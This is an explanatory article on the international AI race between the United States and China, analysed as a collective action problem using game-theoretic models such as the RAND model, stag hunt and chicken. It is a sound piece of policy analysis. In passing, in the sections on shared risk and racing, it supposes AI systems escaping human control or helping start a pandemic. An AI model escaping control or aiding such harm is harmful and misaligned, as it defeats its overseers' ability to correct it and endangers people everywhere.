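# The AI race between states as a collective action problem, and the limits of the model

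## What is meant by an AI race and a collective action problem

An AI race is a competition in which each state speeds up its AI development because it expects its rivals to do the same or fears their lead. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, whose governments both treat AI as a source of national power. The White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), in July 2025. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan's goal as AI supremacy over China, on grounds of national security. China's State Council published a national plan in 2017 that aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Both governments have also tried to get ahead in the most advanced semiconductors, the chips that AI development depends on. In 2022, the United States subsidised chip factories at home, barred subsidy recipients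 from building the most advanced plants in China, and tightened its limits on chip exports (*International Races for Risky Technologies*, 2022).

Many people who worry about this competition think that both countries would be better off if both developed AI more slowly, but that either would be worse off if it slowed down alone. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. The idea is common in research on AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, finds it in about 14 to 16 per cent of the papers in each group it compares. Those papers mostly agree that competition weakens safety precautions, but disagree about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) leaves open the more basic question of whether a development race will produce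 a collective action problem at all.

### Three things called a race

In a patent race, two firms look for the same drug. The firm that files first gets the patent, and the other gets nothing, even if it was only a week behind. People who describe AI development as this kind of race usually put the finish line at artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) or at superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, argued that states could easily start such a race if they feared that the first to build superintelligence would gain a large strategic advantage.

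An arms race has no finish line. Each state adds to its forces because the other has added to its own, and the balance between them matters in any given year. A state that falls behind is in danger for a time, but it can catch up.

Ordinary economic rivalry is milder. A carmaker loses sales when a competitor brings out a better car, but buyers gain, suppliers may sell to both firms, and the second-best carmaker can do very well. Countries competing to sell AI services, or to use AI in their own industries, are often in this position.

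The US plan combines these meanings of "race". Its title implies that there will be a winner, while its opening quotation describes technologies that could change the balance of power and also start new industries. Critics have objected to the word "race" for this reason. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* calls it a winner-takes-all idea that fits the technology badly, and *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, divides the competition into two contests with different rules and stakes. How much a state loses by slowing down depends on which meaning applies. In a contest with a finish line, a state might lose everything by delaying a month, whereas in a market it would lose roughly a month's sales. Evidence that the United States and China compete hard over chips and exports is therefore weak evidence that either would lose too much by pausing.

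### Players, strategies and payoffs

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a simple example, two villages, East and West, draw water from the same lake and empty their sewage into it. Each can build a treatment plant at a cost of 6. Every plant makes the lake cleaner, which is worth 4 to each village, whoever paid for it.

The villages are the *players*. Each has two *strategies*, to build or not to build. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, which can include fairness or its reputation. When both build, each gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. When East builds alone, it gets 4 − 6 = −2 and West gets 4. When neither builds, each gets 0.

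If West builds a plant, East gets 2 by building one too and 4 by not building. If West does not build, East gets −2 by building and 0 by not building. Not building is therefore East's *dominant strategy*, the choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. West faces the same payoffs, so neither village builds. This result is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. Here both villages get 0, although they would get 2 each if both built.

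A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt, chicken and deadlock, which also appear in the debate on AI, differ from it in how the players rank the outcomes.

### When a shared interest fails to produce shared action

A collective action problem is a situation in which actors who each do what is best for themselves end up with a result they all like less than one they could have reached together. *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021), a review of the research on AI, starts with the broader idea of collective action, which it defines as any case in which the actions of two or more agents combine to achieve a result. Collective action becomes a problem when the agents' separate interests conflict with the result they would all prefer.

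In a collective action problem, the players themselves must prefer the cooperative outcome. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, makes this point against the economist Scott Barrett, who had treated a worldwide ban on genetic enhancement as a good for all countries. The theory of collective action covers only outcomes that everyone desires, which may differ from outcomes that are desirable according to some moral theory. To show that the United States and China face a collective action problem over AI, an outside expert has to show that both governments would rank a joint slowdown above a joint race. The expert's own belief that both countries would be safer if they slowed down is not enough.

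In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that a group may fail to act even when its members plainly share an interest, contrary to the common assumption that groups act to further their common interests. A member of a large group bears the whole cost of its own contribution, receives a small share of the benefit, and enjoys what the others provide whether or not it contributes. It is therefore tempted to *free-ride*, to take the benefit and leave the cost to others. Olson allowed exceptions. A group may force its members to contribute or reward those who do, and a small group may manage without either. In what he called a privileged group, one member gains so much from the good that it will supply the good alone. For example, if East valued each plant at 7 instead of 4, it would build at a cost of 6 whatever West did.

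Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that great powers might play this role for AI, for example by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests. They add that powers acting alone may also provoke one another to race harder. Olson was most pessimistic about large groups, and the United States and China are a group of two. That is some reason for hope, but even a group of two can fail to cooperate, as the two villages on the lake do.

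Collective action is also harder for states because no government stands above them. De Neufville and Baum sort the remedies for collective action problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned. A national government can make its own companies contribute, but the United States and China must rely mostly on self-organisation between themselves. Barrett (1999) argued that an international system without central authority may be unable to sustain the best joint outcome, and that it certainly cannot do so in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Cooperation can fail even when the stakes are high. In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (2016), Barrett describes conditions under which rational players make a catastrophe certain although it is in their collective interest to avoid it.

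Racing and collective action problems can each occur without the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a collective action problem without a race, in which countries gain when others restrict dangerous AI but prefer to keep their own advantages, so all of them invest too little in safety. If two governments both prefer a fast race to joint restraint, they are racing but, judged by their own preferences, have no collective action problem. De Neufville (2021), in a summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a race could bring useful AI sooner. It becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in winning conflicts with the general interest in safe AI.

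### Shared risk

The usual reason for expecting such a conflict is *shared risk*, the chance of a disaster that harms every state, whichever one caused it. For example, an AI system might escape human control or help someone start a pandemic. A state that hurries bears only part of this risk, and the rest falls on countries that had no say in the decision, much as one village's sewage reaches the other.

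Suppose that speeding up is worth 3 to the state that does it, but adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each of two rival states would lose 100. If one state speeds up, both face an added expected loss of 2 (2 per cent of 100), so the faster state gains 1 overall and its rival loses 2. If both speed up, each gains 3 but has an added expected loss of 4, which leaves each 1 worse off than if both had held back. Speeding up is still the dominant strategy, meaning that each state does better by it whatever the other does. It yields 1 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −2 if the rival speeds up.

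Let *g* be a state's gain from speeding up, *r* the chance of disaster that each state adds by doing so, *L* the loss to each state from a disaster, and *n* the number of states. A state that considers only itself speeds up when *g* is greater than *rL*. If all of them speed up, all of them lose when *g* is less than *nrL*. The collective action problem exists only when both conditions hold. If the added risk were four percentage points instead of two, each state's own expected loss would be 4, more than its gain of 3, and each would hold back without any agreement. A greater danger can remove the problem, provided that governments believe in it. If they think *r* is close to zero, they will race and see no collective loss to avoid.

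### Two neighbouring ideas

In a *coordination problem*, the players mostly want the same thing and only need to agree on how to get it. For example, drivers must all keep to the same side of the road, but it matters little which side. De Neufville's example for AI is the development of common platforms. Once everyone has adopted a standard, nobody gains by leaving it, so the agreement largely enforces itself. A promise to hold back does not enforce itself if each party would do better by breaking it. Barrett's book makes a similar distinction in a scheme that AI Impacts reproduces. Enforcement is not a great difficulty for common standards, but it is a difficulty for "mutual restraint", his term for goods that countries supply by refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons.

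A treaty can sometimes turn one kind of problem into something close to the other. Anomaly, following Barrett, contrasts two environmental agreements. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had signed, which made joining the better choice for each country. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied to the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. Anomaly adds that the chemicals covered by Montreal had cheap substitutes, whereas fossil fuels did not. Skilful drafting helped Montreal, but so did the fact that countries had to give up little. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would see limits on its own AI development as a very large sacrifice.

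In a *security dilemma*, states that want only to be safe can become rivals, because the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of it in 1978. He thought the dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI, since a model that finds flaws in software can be used to repair them or to exploit them.

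In a security dilemma, the harm falls on the rival, and the state that causes it may feel secure, at least until the rival responds. Shared risk falls on the racing state too. Either problem can exist without the other. Even if AI were certain never to escape control, the United States and China could frighten each other into a build-up that left both poorer and no safer. A hurried project in either country could also harm both, even if they trusted each other's intentions completely.

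### How separate efforts add up

In the lake example, every plant does the same amount of good, so the result is the sum of their efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that efforts can combine in other ways. Sometimes the result depends on the smallest contribution, as a chain depends on its weakest link, and sometimes only the largest counts. Barrett applied the same division to goods that benefit all countries. Slowing climate change depends on the total of national efforts. Eradicating polio requires every country, because the disease can spread again from the last one that has it. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one country with a good enough missile.

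The game depends on how the villages' efforts combine, even when costs and benefits stay similar. In the table below, a plant always costs 6, and a lake with two plants is always worth 8 to each village.

| How efforts combine | Both build | Only East builds (East, West) | Neither builds | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: each plant is worth 4 to each village | 2, 2 | −2, 4 | 0, 0 | Neither builds |
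| Weakest member: the lake is worth 8 to each, but only with two plants | 2, 2 | −6, 0 | 0, 0 | Both build, or neither does |
| Single best effort: one plant is enough to make the lake worth 8 to each | 2, 2 | 2, 8 | 0, 0 | Exactly one village builds |

Under the weakest-member rule, a village gains nothing by free-riding, because if it does not build, it gets a dirty lake. The villages fail only if they doubt each other. Under the best-effort rule, one plant is enough, and each village would like the other to pay for it. If the price rises from 6 to 9, neither builds, although a single plant would be worth 16 to the two villages together. This agrees with Hirshleifer's general result that the shortfall tends to be smaller under the weakest-member rule, and larger under the best-effort rule, than under the ordinary sum. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest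 Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three versions with players moving in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

Blomquist and colleagues classify avoiding an AI disaster as a weakest-member case because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. However, Hirshleifer's comforting result does not carry over to the AI race, because a state that breaks a joint slowdown may gain the lead, whereas a village that fails to build gains nothing when its neighbour has built. AI Impacts therefore places the race under mutual restraint, where one defector can spoil the outcome for all and may also profit from doing so.

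A safety discovery, such as a reliable way to keep a powerful system under control, depends more on the single best effort, because one laboratory can find it and the whole world can use it. AI Impacts expected governments to seriously attempt such discoveries if they were not racing. But the discovery protects people only when developers apply it, and if a single careless developer can cause the disaster, safety again depends on the weakest member. Whoever makes the discovery may also want to keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work on safety also makes systems more powerful. For example, better methods for seeing how a model reaches its answers could improve both oversight and the model, and a state may not want to share them with a rival.

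The number of states involved has opposite effects in the two cases. Varian gives the mathematics in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, written with computer security in mind. Each actor chooses an effort *x* at a cost of *c* per unit and receives *v* if the system works. The chance that it works, *P*, rises with the combined effort *F*. Depending on the case, *F* is the sum of the separate efforts, the smallest of them or the largest. Each actor adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds in expected benefit. If *v* is 1 for everyone and *P* = 1 − e^(−*F*), an actor working alone stops when the chance of success reaches 1 − *c*.

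If two states have safety costs of 0.1 and 0.2, then under the sum rule the state with the lower cost does all the work, the other free-rides, and the chance of success is 90 per cent. Under the weakest-member rule the chance is at best 80 per cent, because any effort beyond the level chosen by the state with the higher cost is wasted. If a third state joins with a cost of 0.5, the chance stays at 90 per cent under the sum rule but falls to at best 50 per cent under the weakest-member rule, although the three states would choose about 73 per cent if they maximised their joint payoff. Under the weakest-member rule, adding a state can never raise the chance of success, and adding one with a higher cost than the others will lower it.

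In Varian's model, the number of actors makes no difference under this rule if all have the same costs and benefits. This is too optimistic for AI if each project carries a separate chance of accident. If that chance is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent with two equally careful projects and about 40 per cent with ten. However, more projects also make a safety discovery more likely. If each has a 20 per cent chance of finding a safety method, the chance that at least one finds it is 36 per cent with two projects and 89 per cent with ten.

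The number of relevant actors depends on the disaster. If only the most advanced systems could cause it, the relevant actors are the few developers at the frontier, most of them in the United States and China. If a cheaper system would be enough, as it might be for someone seeking help with a biological weapon, they include every group that can obtain such a system, and an agreement between the two countries would cover much less of the danger.

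## The argument that states race whether or not any of them chooses to

Many people who build advanced AI say they want it to develop more slowly. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, over 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for developers to improve their models more slowly. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival companies, publicly agreed with Amodei. A day after Amodei's call, reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted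 to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins".

A common explanation for this situation is that competition between states leaves nobody free to slow down. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that the case for racing looks straightforward but rests on several unstated premises, each of which needs its own analysis.

### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

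1. States set the pace of AI development, and each wants to be ahead.
2. The state that arrives first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. Restraint costs speed, because a state that takes more care develops AI more slowly.
4. The risk of disaster is shared, so a state that races bears only part of the risk it creates.
5. No state can bind the others to an agreement or check that they are keeping it.
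6. If one state stops, others will build the same technology anyway.

*Conclusion:* states race because of the situation they are in, even if none of them wishes to.

A state that expects a lasting advantage from leading in AI has a reason to hurry. Other countries share the risk this creates, so the risk looks smaller to the state's own government than it is for the world. A worried government cannot make the world safe by stopping alone, because its rivals would carry on. This reasoning applies even if no government is hostile or reckless. The following sections test its premises.

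American officials usually stress the advantage of being first. Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors, collect several examples in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Vice President Vance feared that a pause for safety might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, acknowledged that moving fast carries risks, but said that the "risks of not moving fast enough" outweigh those of imperfect alignment, in which an AI system's aims do not quite match those of its users.

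Company leaders also claim that others would build the technology anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic likewise holds that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, since Chinese projects would move ahead if they slowed further. He thinks any agreement with China would need strong verification, or would have to be so limited that a breach gave neither side a decisive military advantage. In his view, a broad agreement to slow AI development would be much harder, because each side would have an enormous incentive to break it.

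Chinese officials tend to describe AI in other terms. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites an article by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, that compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The gains from electricity went to the countries that used it widely, and no country won by having it first. A government that thinks of AI this way has less reason to believe that being first brings a lasting advantage, although it may still want to lead.

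The Chinese response to Amodei's essay shows how hard it is for rivals to agree on restraint. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, described his proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei did support continued limits on chip exports to China while calling for coordination. An American reader may think the limits make it safe for the United States to slow down, but a Chinese reader can as easily conclude that the call to slow down is meant to make the limits permanent.

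### Four claims that people run together

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a belief in Washington that maximum acceleration, together with denying China chips and technology, is "the only rational play". Phrases like this combine four claims:

- Racing is an equilibrium. If the others race, a state does best by racing too.
- Racing is the only equilibrium. No other set of choices would be stable.
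- One state's restraint would change nothing.
- Racing is therefore justified.

A thought experiment shows that racing can be an equilibrium while the other three claims are false. Suppose that state A is two years ahead of state B in building a powerful but dangerous AI system. Each can either hurry or spend an extra year on safety. If both make the same choice, A stays two years ahead. If only A hurries, its lead grows to three years, and if only B hurries, the lead shrinks to one. Both states mind losing ground more than they like gaining it, so losing a year lowers a state's payoff by 3, while gaining a year raises it by 1. As in the earlier example of shared risk, each state that hurries also adds two percentage points to the chance of disaster, which lowers both states' expected payoffs by 2.

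| Payoffs (A, B) | B takes the extra year | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the extra year | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| A hurries | −1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B hurries, A gets −4 by hurrying and −5 by taking the extra year, so A hurries too. The same is true for B, so racing is an equilibrium. Both taking the extra year is also an equilibrium. If each expects the other to take it, neither has a reason to hurry, because hurrying alone yields −1 instead of 0.

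A's restraint would also lower the risk of disaster. If B can see A taking the extra year, B's best reply is to take it too. Even if B hurried anyway, the added chance of disaster would be two percentage points instead of four, and A would still be a year ahead. The race is also hard to justify, because it leaves each state 4 worse off than joint restraint and exposes every other country to the same danger.

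The result depends on the numbers. If gaining a year is worth 3, the same amount a state loses by falling a year behind, a state that hurries alone gets 1. Hurrying is then the dominant strategy and racing is the only equilibrium. If B hurries, A's restraint would still halve the added danger, but A would end up with −5 instead of −4. Supporters of the claim that racing is the only stable outcome therefore need to show that getting further ahead is worth a great deal to each state. Showing that states fear falling behind is not enough, because they also fear it in the example with two equilibria.

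One state's restraint changes nothing only if its rival will hurry regardless and the rival's project alone carries the whole danger. People who say that others will get there anyway often have something like this in mind. But the second condition can also make joint restraint more stable. Suppose hurrying adds four percentage points to the chance of disaster, whether one state hurries or both do. A state that hurries while its rival holds back then creates all of the added danger. Even if gaining a year is worth 3, the state loses 4 in expected harm, a net result of −1, so it does better to hold back too. Believing that a rival's project would bring the same danger anyway therefore gives a state a reason to race only if it already expects the rival to race.

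American companies are ahead by months, not two years, according to reports Kumari cites. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over more research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel, so slowing down might reduce the United States' overall speed little or not at all. Parrack considers how the advantage could fail, for example if China pooled its computing power while American companies could not, or if export controls broke down. If Parrack is right, Amodei's rule that a country can slow down as far as its lead allows leaves much more room than a gap of a few months suggests.

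An equilibrium describes what states will do when each pursues its own interests, not whether racing is justified. The payoffs in the table leave out everyone who lives outside A and B. They also assume how bad a rival's victory would be, which is what the two sides of the debate most often dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing artificial general intelligence before authoritarian ones do. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster can defend accepting a few percentage points of extra risk to prevent it. President Trump goes further and suggests that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, as Superville and Tang report.

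Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing also count against it. The case assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational actors that put survival first. But if a government's rivals are rational and expect the same advantage, they have strong reasons to stop it from racing, by war if necessary. They add that a race would raise the chance of losing control of the system and would undermine liberal democracy, which many supporters of racing want to protect. Their argument is strongest against people who expect the advantage to be enormous. A government that expects only a modest lead in industry and weapons has less to gain from racing, but its rivals also have less reason to go to war over it.

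### Competition that selects for new technology

Some writers make a broader argument that does not depend on AI or on the United States and China. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, because inventors, companies and governments plainly make choices. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited version of the view and proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism.

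The mechanism resembles natural selection. Societies try out many technologies and ways of organising themselves, some of which make a state richer or stronger in war. A state without them becomes vulnerable to conquest or coercion by states that have them, so it either adopts them or loses its power. After enough time, most of the remaining powerful states have adopted them, whatever their rulers and peoples would have preferred. Conquest can be rare, since a government that sees the danger coming will often adopt the technology first.

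Dafoe argued that accounts stressing human choice and accounts stressing the momentum of technology can each be right under particular conditions, depending above all on the scale of analysis. A single government can refuse a useful weapon and survive for a decade, but over a century and across a continent, competition has time to eliminate the states that refused it. The mechanism also needs strong competition and a technology that gives its users a real advantage. Japan's rulers were able to restrict firearms and foreign contact for more than two hundred years while no strong rival threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rebuilt its army, navy and industry on Western lines within a few decades.

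Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, reach a similar view of technology adoption. They argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how strongly they compete. Greater competition makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed adoption. But Milner and Solstad also note that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. A state can often meet this pressure by copying quickly, without having to be first.

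For AI, Dafoe's mechanism supports a weaker conclusion than the race argument needs. It makes it likely that the major powers will eventually use AI throughout their economies and armed forces. But it does not determine whether the most powerful systems arrive in 2028 or 2035, or how much testing they undergo first, and a slowdown would change both. A seven-year delay is very short on the timescale over which the mechanism works best, but it could matter greatly to the people trying to make the systems safe.

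Selection through competition also protects poorly against shared risk. If a hasty state's new explosives blow up in its own depots, its rivals gain on it and other states learn to be more careful. But if a disaster harms every state, the careful ones gain nothing from their caution, and the hasty ones were ahead until it happened.

### The race as a self-fulfilling belief

In the example with the two-year lead, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. State A does better to take the extra year if it thinks the chance that B will hurry is below one half, and better to hurry if it thinks the chance is higher than that. If news reports or lobbyists convince A's government that B is racing, A will hurry. B will then have good reason to hurry too, even if it hadn't planned to.

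Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race. Their concerns included cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation, but accepted that the talk of a race reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announced aim of global leadership in AI.

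Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric of the race, calling the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" (quoted in Transformer) and warning that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage that gives the reasoning. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. In practice, the companies racing towards artificial general intelligence are mostly American and racing one another.

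Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, which it describes as the most comprehensive blueprint for the country's national AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led project to build such a system would require. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, and that his company, OpenAI, needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

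Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no finish line and that knowledge about it leaks quickly to competitors, but they also describe how believing in a race could create one. They call this a *hyperstition*, a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires. One government treats AI as a race and invests more. Its rival takes the investment as a sign of aggressive intent and responds in kind, which then seems to prove that the race was real from the start. This is the security dilemma, but set off by a belief about the other side's plans. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it has already changed Chinese policy. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained about the opening of the US action plan, which announces a race for global dominance, saying it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety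 measures. That is one person's account of a debate inside China, and it does not show that the government changed course.

But a rival's build-up can be real whatever anyone calls it. On Transformer's own account, American fears of losing a race to China emerged in 2017, the year of China's national AI plan, so the fears were at least partly a response to something China had done. The heads of several Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build artificial general intelligence. Graylin, who thinks Washington has misdiagnosed the race, still grants that the competition is real. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. American officials in the late 1950s greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union was building them. Believing too little in a race can also be dangerous, since in the example above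 the worst result for either state, −5, comes from holding back while the other hurries.

Governments can test such beliefs only as well as they can observe each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Each government must therefore rely heavily on guesses about the other's intentions. In October 2026, they judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urged the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so.

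## Which game the states are playing

The payoffs determine how much a government's guesses about its rival matter. In a prisoner's dilemma they make no difference, because racing is best whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt a government does best by matching its rival, so its choice depends on whether it expects the rival to race or hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, presents a small model that produces either game, depending on four numbers.

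### The RAND model

Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them will be the first to develop artificial general intelligence. The four numbers are:

- *A*, the value of being first;
- *B*, the value of being second and adopting what the other country has built;
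- *x*, the chance that a cautious country is first when its rival accelerates, which is below one half;
- *c*, a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates, standing for loss of control, misuse and war.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. Each therefore gets 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* if both hold back, and 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*, and its cautious rival gets *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*.

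Suppose the rival holds back. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second, so the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the price is *c*. Accelerating pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival accelerates, both countries will bear *c* anyway, and a country that accelerates too raises its chance of being first from *x* to 0.5. The gain is the same as before, and accelerating adds no further harm, so it is always the best reply to acceleration. If the inequality holds, accelerating is also the best reply to restraint, which makes it dominant. Since joint acceleration leaves each country *c* worse off than joint restraint, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than the gain, joint restraint and joint acceleration are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination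 game. Because both countries prefer joint restraint to joint acceleration, it is a stag hunt.

### One model, four games

Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.3. The gain from racing, *g*, is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Changing only the cost of racing can produce all four games that appear in the debate on AI.

| Cost of racing | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
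| *c* = 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *c* = 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 | Stag hunt |
| *c* = 1, plus 2 more if both race | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 3 | Chicken |
| *c* = −1 | 6 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 7 | Deadlock |

With *c* = 1, a country gets 6.6 instead of 6 by racing against a cautious rival, and 5 instead of 3.4 by racing against a hasty one. Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both were cautious.

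With *c* = 3, racing against a cautious rival yields 4.6 and joint restraint yields 6, so neither country wants to race if it trusts the other to show restraint. The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them help, while each can catch a hare alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint yields 6*p* + 1.4(1 − *p*) and racing yields 4.6*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above about 53 per cent. The threshold is *g*/*c*, so the more countries fear a disaster, the less they need to trust each other. If *c* were 16, the threshold would be 10 per cent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) also finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation, in games where the two states can sabotage each other.

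In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. If both countries race and their rivalry brings them closer to war, joint racing may lower each country's payoff by 2 more than a race by one country alone would. Each then gets 3, less than the 3.4 it would get by holding back while the other races. In equilibrium one country races and the other holds back, and each wants to be the one that races. Here, trust encourages racing rather than restraint, because a country does better to race if it thinks its rival has more than a 40 per cent chance of holding back. A government also benefits from looking reckless, since if it convinces its rival that it will race in any event, it can expect the rival to hold back. If both governments try this, they both end up racing, which is the worst outcome in the game.

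A negative *c* means that speed does more good than harm. Joint racing then gives each country 7 and joint restraint gives 6, so racing causes them no shared loss. Abraham and colleagues call a negative *c* implausible because they read it as a claim that uncontrolled AI would benefit everyone. But their one-shot model keeps *A* and *B* the same however soon the technology arrives, so it leaves out the value of getting new medicines or faster growth a few years earlier. A government that counts those benefits and thinks the danger is small could reasonably arrive at a negative *c*. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is also a deadlock in each round, and only the risk that builds up over the rounds makes it a dilemma.

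### Whether a second racer adds danger

In the RAND model, *c* is the same whether one country races or both do. A country that joins a race already under way therefore adds no danger, and the model's assumptions make racing the best reply to a rival that races. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption about *c* among the model's limitations and note that a different one would change the game.

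Let *c* be the danger that the first racer creates and *d* the further danger that a second one adds, each measured as a loss to each country. Racing is the best reply to restraint when *c* is less than *g*, and the best reply to racing when *d* is less than *g*. If both are positive and less than *g*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only *c* is greater than *g*, it is a stag hunt, and if only *d* is greater, it is chicken. If both are greater, each country does best by holding back whatever the other does, which game theorists call *harmony*. The RAND model sets *d* at zero, which excludes chicken and harmony for any positive *c*, as long as haste helps a country to be first and being first is better than being second.

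When each racer adds the same danger, as in the earlier example of shared risk, *c* equals *d*. As the danger grows, the game then changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony, with no stag hunt in between. (The two equilibria in the example of the two-year lead arose instead because each state minded losing ground more than it liked gaining it.) People who describe the AI race as a stag hunt are therefore often assuming that the first racer adds most of the danger.

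Whether that is true depends on the disaster. If the danger is that the first superintelligence escapes control, a second project adds little risk, except by leaving the leader less time for tests. If the danger is accidents or stolen models, each hasty project adds roughly its own share of risk. The risk of war may come mainly from a second country joining the race, or it may be greatest when one country is about to win. Which game the states are playing depends more on these differences than on the total danger.

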